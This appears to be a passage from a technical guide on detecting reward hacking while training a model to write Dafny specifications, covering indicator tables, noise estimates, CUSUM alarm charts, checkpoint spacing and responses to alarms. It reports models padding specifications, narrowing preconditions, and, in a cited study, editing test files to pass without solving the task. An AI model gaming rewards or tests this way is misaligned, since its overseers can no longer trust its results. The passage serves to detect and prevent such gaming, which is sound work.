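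A script can detect preconditions that are too narrow by running them on stored valid inputs. Suppose the list for `Max` has 20 arrays, of which 2 are empty, 3 have one element and 15 are longer. A specification without a precondition admits all 20, `a.Length > 0` admits 18, and `a.Length == 1`, which escaped the vacuity checks, admits only 3. If the task also forbids some inputs, the script should record the share of those that the precondition rejects, because otherwise a model could score 100% by never writing a precondition.

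The indicators are more informative in combination.

| Change on the same tasks | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Verification rises, kill rate and reduced clause count fall | the model is leaving out clauses that are hard to prove |
| Raw clause count rises, reduced count stays level | padding |
| Verification rises, share of valid inputs admitted falls | preconditions are getting narrower |
| Kill rate rises, verification and acceptance of correct outputs fall | specifications are becoming false |
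| Compilation falls along with everything else | a formatting problem or unstable training |

Some evidence suggests that simple counts can give an early warning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the citation count in the model's answers separated the run described above from all the others within the first third of training, while the word count looked normal. In a run with a second flawed verifier, which checked only recall, the verifier's reward ended at 0.974 against a true reward of 0.692, and citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4. The citation count worked because it measured the quantity the model was exploiting. For a model that pads its specifications, the gap between the raw and reduced clause counts could give a similar warning.

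### When harder tasks start to verify

Developers often average the kill rate over verified specifications, because a specification that fails verification may be false. But the set of verified tasks changes during training, and the average can change with it.

Suppose 20 panel tasks verify at one checkpoint, with an average kill rate of 0.8. At a later checkpoint, the same 20 verify, still averaging 0.8, along with 40 harder tasks whose specifications average 0.5. The overall average falls by a quarter, to (20 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.6, even though no specification got worse and the model can now do 40 more tasks.

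The opposite error is more dangerous. If the original 20 had fallen to 0.6 and the 40 new ones had come in at 0.9, the average would have stayed at 0.8 and hidden the decline.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the same effect in a study of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the intended task. A common measure is the share of all accepted answers that are wrong, pooled across prompts. In their experiment, this share would rise by 0.057 even if the share on each prompt never changed. The model's accepted answers were more often wrong on prompts where it rarely passed, and training makes it pass those prompts more often, so they make up more of the pool. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the share for each prompt first and then average over prompts.

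Counting every unverified task as zero doesn't solve the problem, because a gain in verification can outweigh a loss in specification strength. Over 200 tasks, the kill rate in the first example would rise from 16/200 = 0.08 to 36/200 = 0.18. If the specifications for the original 20 tasks had weakened to a kill rate of 0.5, the overall rate would still have risen, to 0.15.

The better comparison uses only the tasks that verify at both checkpoints. In the first example, these are the original 20, and their kill rate hasn't changed. Developers should report this kill rate along with how many tasks have started or stopped verifying and each group's kill rate. The shared tasks are likely to be the easier ones, so developers can learn little from the comparison about specifications for hard tasks until those tasks have verified at two checkpoints. Making eight attempts per task helps because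 a task then drops out only if all eight fail.

### Telling drift from noise

If 70% of specifications on 200 tasks match their references, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032

or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%, so a single reading of 67% at the next checkpoint would prove nothing. For an average kill rate of 0.70, the standard error is at most this large, and usually smaller because many tasks have scores between 0 and 1.

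Testing each checkpoint on the same tasks reduces the noise in a comparison. With two separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 0.032 × √2, or 0.046. If both checkpoints use the same 200 tasks, it is 0.046 × √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores across tasks. This gives 0.032 when r = 0.5 and 0.014 when r = 0.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation where practical.

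Repeated attempts at each task reduce noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to the model's random sampling. For a test of 164 questions, it reports a paired standard error of about 4%, which falls to between 1% and 2% with averaging. On a fixed panel, the tasks are the same at every checkpoint, so sampling is the main source of noise in the trend. If the variance between attempts at the same task averages 0.10, a reading from 200 tasks has a sampling error of 0.022 with one attempt per task and 0.008 with eight.

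The model's weights also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so scores can move a little without any lasting change. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates this noise by comparing several intermediate checkpoints, and reports that tests with high noise between checkpoints are also noisy across random seeds and data orders. A developer can estimate the noise by taking the standard deviation of the score differences between neighbouring checkpoints and dividing it by √2. A slow trend barely affects this estimate, but would inflate the standard deviation of the scores themselves.

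### A cumulative-sum chart

A slow decline may never produce one reading that looks alarming. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls until they become hard to attribute to chance. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and notes that both quality control and machine learning use it. To detect a fall, the developer calculates

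S_new = max(0, S_old + baseline − reading − allowance)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. The allowance is a small shortfall that the chart ignores at each checkpoint. The maximum with zero stops a long run of good readings from offsetting a later decline.

The table uses a baseline of 0.70, an allowance of 0.01 and a limit of 0.06.

| Checkpoint | Reading | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | S |
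|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 | -0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

S equals the limit at the fifth checkpoint and exceeds it at the sixth, which raises the alarm. A rule that required a single checkpoint to fall 0.06 below the baseline would not have raised an alarm, because the largest shortfall is 0.05.

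The single-drop rule would have raised an alarm at the next checkpoint if the decline had continued to 0.64, so the chart might give only one checkpoint's extra warning here. Its advantage is greater when a decline levels off. If readings fall to 0.67 and stay there, S grows by 0.02 each time and passes the limit at the fourth such reading, while the single-drop rule never raises an alarm.

The chart's false alarm rate depends on the noise in each reading. The figures below come from a standard approximation that assumes the readings are independent and normally distributed, and that the baseline is known exactly.

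| Measurement | Noise per reading | Checkpoints between false alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 new tasks each time, one attempt | 0.032 | about 19 |
| Fixed panel, one attempt | 0.022 | about 70 |
| Fixed panel, eight attempts | 0.008 | too many to matter |

Fluctuations in the weights add to the noise, so false alarms will be more frequent in practice. Running several charts also produces more of them. If five independent charts each give a false alarm about every 70 checkpoints, the team will get one about every 14. For noisy readings, quality-control textbooks commonly suggest an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of four or five standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.022, the limit would be about 0.09 to 0.11, and the chart in the example above would raise its alarm at the sixth or seventh checkpoint.

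A baseline taken before training can hide a decline. Suppose the kill rate rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while the model learns Dafny, then falls to 0.72. Comparing 0.72 with the 0.70 baseline shows no shortfall. Yan and colleagues' spec superiority rate may have risen and fallen in this way. One solution is to raise the baseline whenever the average of the last three readings exceeds it by 0.03, and to restart S at zero. Using the single best reading instead would set the baseline too high, because that reading is usually partly luck.

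A CUSUM for declines would also have missed the pattern in *Better Call Reward*, where quality never fell. In the second half of training, the average proxy reward was 1.02 and the average true reward 0.03. The developer should plot the training reward alongside the panel indicators and treat it as a reason for review if reward climbs for a long time while quality doesn't improve. Indicators for which a rise can be a problem, such as the raw clause count, need a chart with the sign reversed.

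### How often to measure

More frequent checkpoints give an earlier alarm. If the kill rate falls from 0.70 by 0.001 per training step, the chart above raises an alarm after 50 steps with checkpoints every 10, after 75 with checkpoints every 25, and after 100 with checkpoints every 50. The slower check, which Huang and colleagues timed at 13.5 seconds per program, would take about six machine-hours for 1,600 specifications, or about 120 for 20 checkpoints, and the work can be split across machines.

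Reward hacking can develop quickly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a test file that they could edit. The researchers rewarded models for passing the test and separately recorded whether they had solved the puzzle. Of eight off-the-shelf models, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that hadn't cheated on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% contained cheating. Cheating was near zero when reinforcement learning began, but it emerged within 100 steps, and in two models it peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, hardly cheated. With checkpoints every 50 steps, a developer might have had only two readings before the problem was obvious.

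An earlier run is a poor guide to when hacking will start. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs step by step and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Onset varied widely between repeats of the same training recipe. Using five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same recipe gave an average error of 24%. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset.

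Hacking tended to begin earlier with larger groups of attempts, probably because rare hacks then turn up sooner. A hack that appears in 0.5% of attempts has an 8% chance of appearing in a group of 16 and a 27% chance in a group of 64. Hacking also began earlier when easy tasks came first than it did under many other orderings. Teams that use large groups or put easy tasks first should measure more often.

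Li and colleagues studied how hacks spread from one prompt to another, using 64 multiplication problems and a model with 101,706 parameters. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each problem. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer, but when all 64 shared the same one, it ended at 16% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, so the effect must have come through the shared weights.

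Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer everywhere, and each problem that rejects it has the opposite effect. As the model passes more often, rejections count for more, so a wrong answer can spread early in training and recede later. Li and colleagues don't discuss checkpoint spacing, and their experiment is too small to show how many steps apart checkpoints should be. But their analysis implies that a hack could appear and disappear between two widely spaced checkpoints, leaving both looking clean. It also suggests watching for habits that work on many tasks at once, such as padding, which works because Dafny verifies `500 <= 5000` with any program.

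A team could reasonably start by running the fast indicators every 10 steps, the interval at which Huang and colleagues saved their checkpoints. If slower checks have to run less often, the team should still save every checkpoint so that it can run those checks on the skipped ones after an alarm.

### Responding to an alarm

The team should first rule out a measurement fault. It can rerun the verifier on saved specifications from the baseline checkpoint to confirm that their scores haven't changed, then check whether the compilation rate has dropped. The team should also generate new attempts with the current checkpoint. If the alarm came from unlucky sampling, the new readings should return to the baseline.

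If the decline persists, experts should read specifications from the tasks where the score fell most to find out what the model is now doing. Some of the largest drops will be due to chance, so the team should confirm them with extra attempts before the experts start reading.

To check whether quality has declined, reviewers also need to compare specifications for tasks drawn at random. For each task, a reviewer sees one specification from the earlier checkpoint and one from the current checkpoint, unlabeled and in random order, and decides which is weaker, if either. Suppose the current specification is weaker in 20 of 30 pairs, the earlier one is weaker in 5, and neither is weaker in the other 5. If quality had not changed, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

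Outside evidence matters at this stage because the information available during training may not be enough to tell correct responses from hacked ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which it isn't. Reviewers can use the task description and their own counterexamples, neither of which has to pass through the verifier.

Reviewing 30 pairs at half an hour each takes 15 hours, and Yan and colleagues' entire 3B run took about 20 hours. The team should pause training during the review or risk having to discard whatever the model learns in the meantime.

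The CUSUM also shows roughly when the decline began, at the last checkpoint where S was zero. In the example, this is the second checkpoint, four before the alarm. The team can compare saved checkpoints around that point and look for a change in the training data or the reward that coincides with the decline.

What to do next depends on the cause.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Timeouts, a changed verifier or a formatting problem | fix the measurement or the prompt, then resume |
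| Harder tasks now verify, with no decline on shared tasks | resume |
| A few tasks reward weak specifications | remove or repair those tasks, and resume from before the decline |
| A habit that earns reward on many tasks | change the reward, and resume from before the decline |

Going back to an earlier checkpoint without changing anything else only postpones the problem, since the same reward will favour the same habit. A clean indicator also doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe to return to. Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models hardly cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, yet many had already acquired the tendency to cheat. It is safer to go back somewhat further than the chart suggests and to run a short trial with the new reward before a full run.

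Changing the task order may also help. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four task orderings, and in real runs with those orderings, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary ones. Their simulator learned from runs in which a program had labelled every hack. Weak specifications are harder to label automatically, so a team would first need an indicator that closely matches its reviewers' judgments.

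When several loopholes need closing, the team should start with those that work on the most tasks. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their verifier that each removed 64 wrongly accepted answers. One removed the single wrong answer that all problems shared, and the other removed the 64 answers specific to one problem. At the lower of two learning rates, the model's true accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At the higher rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

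If the repair adds the indicator that raised the alarm to the reward, the team has to replace it on the chart with one based on a new set of mutants or references. Either way, the team needs a new baseline, because readings from before and after a change in the reward don't belong to the same series.
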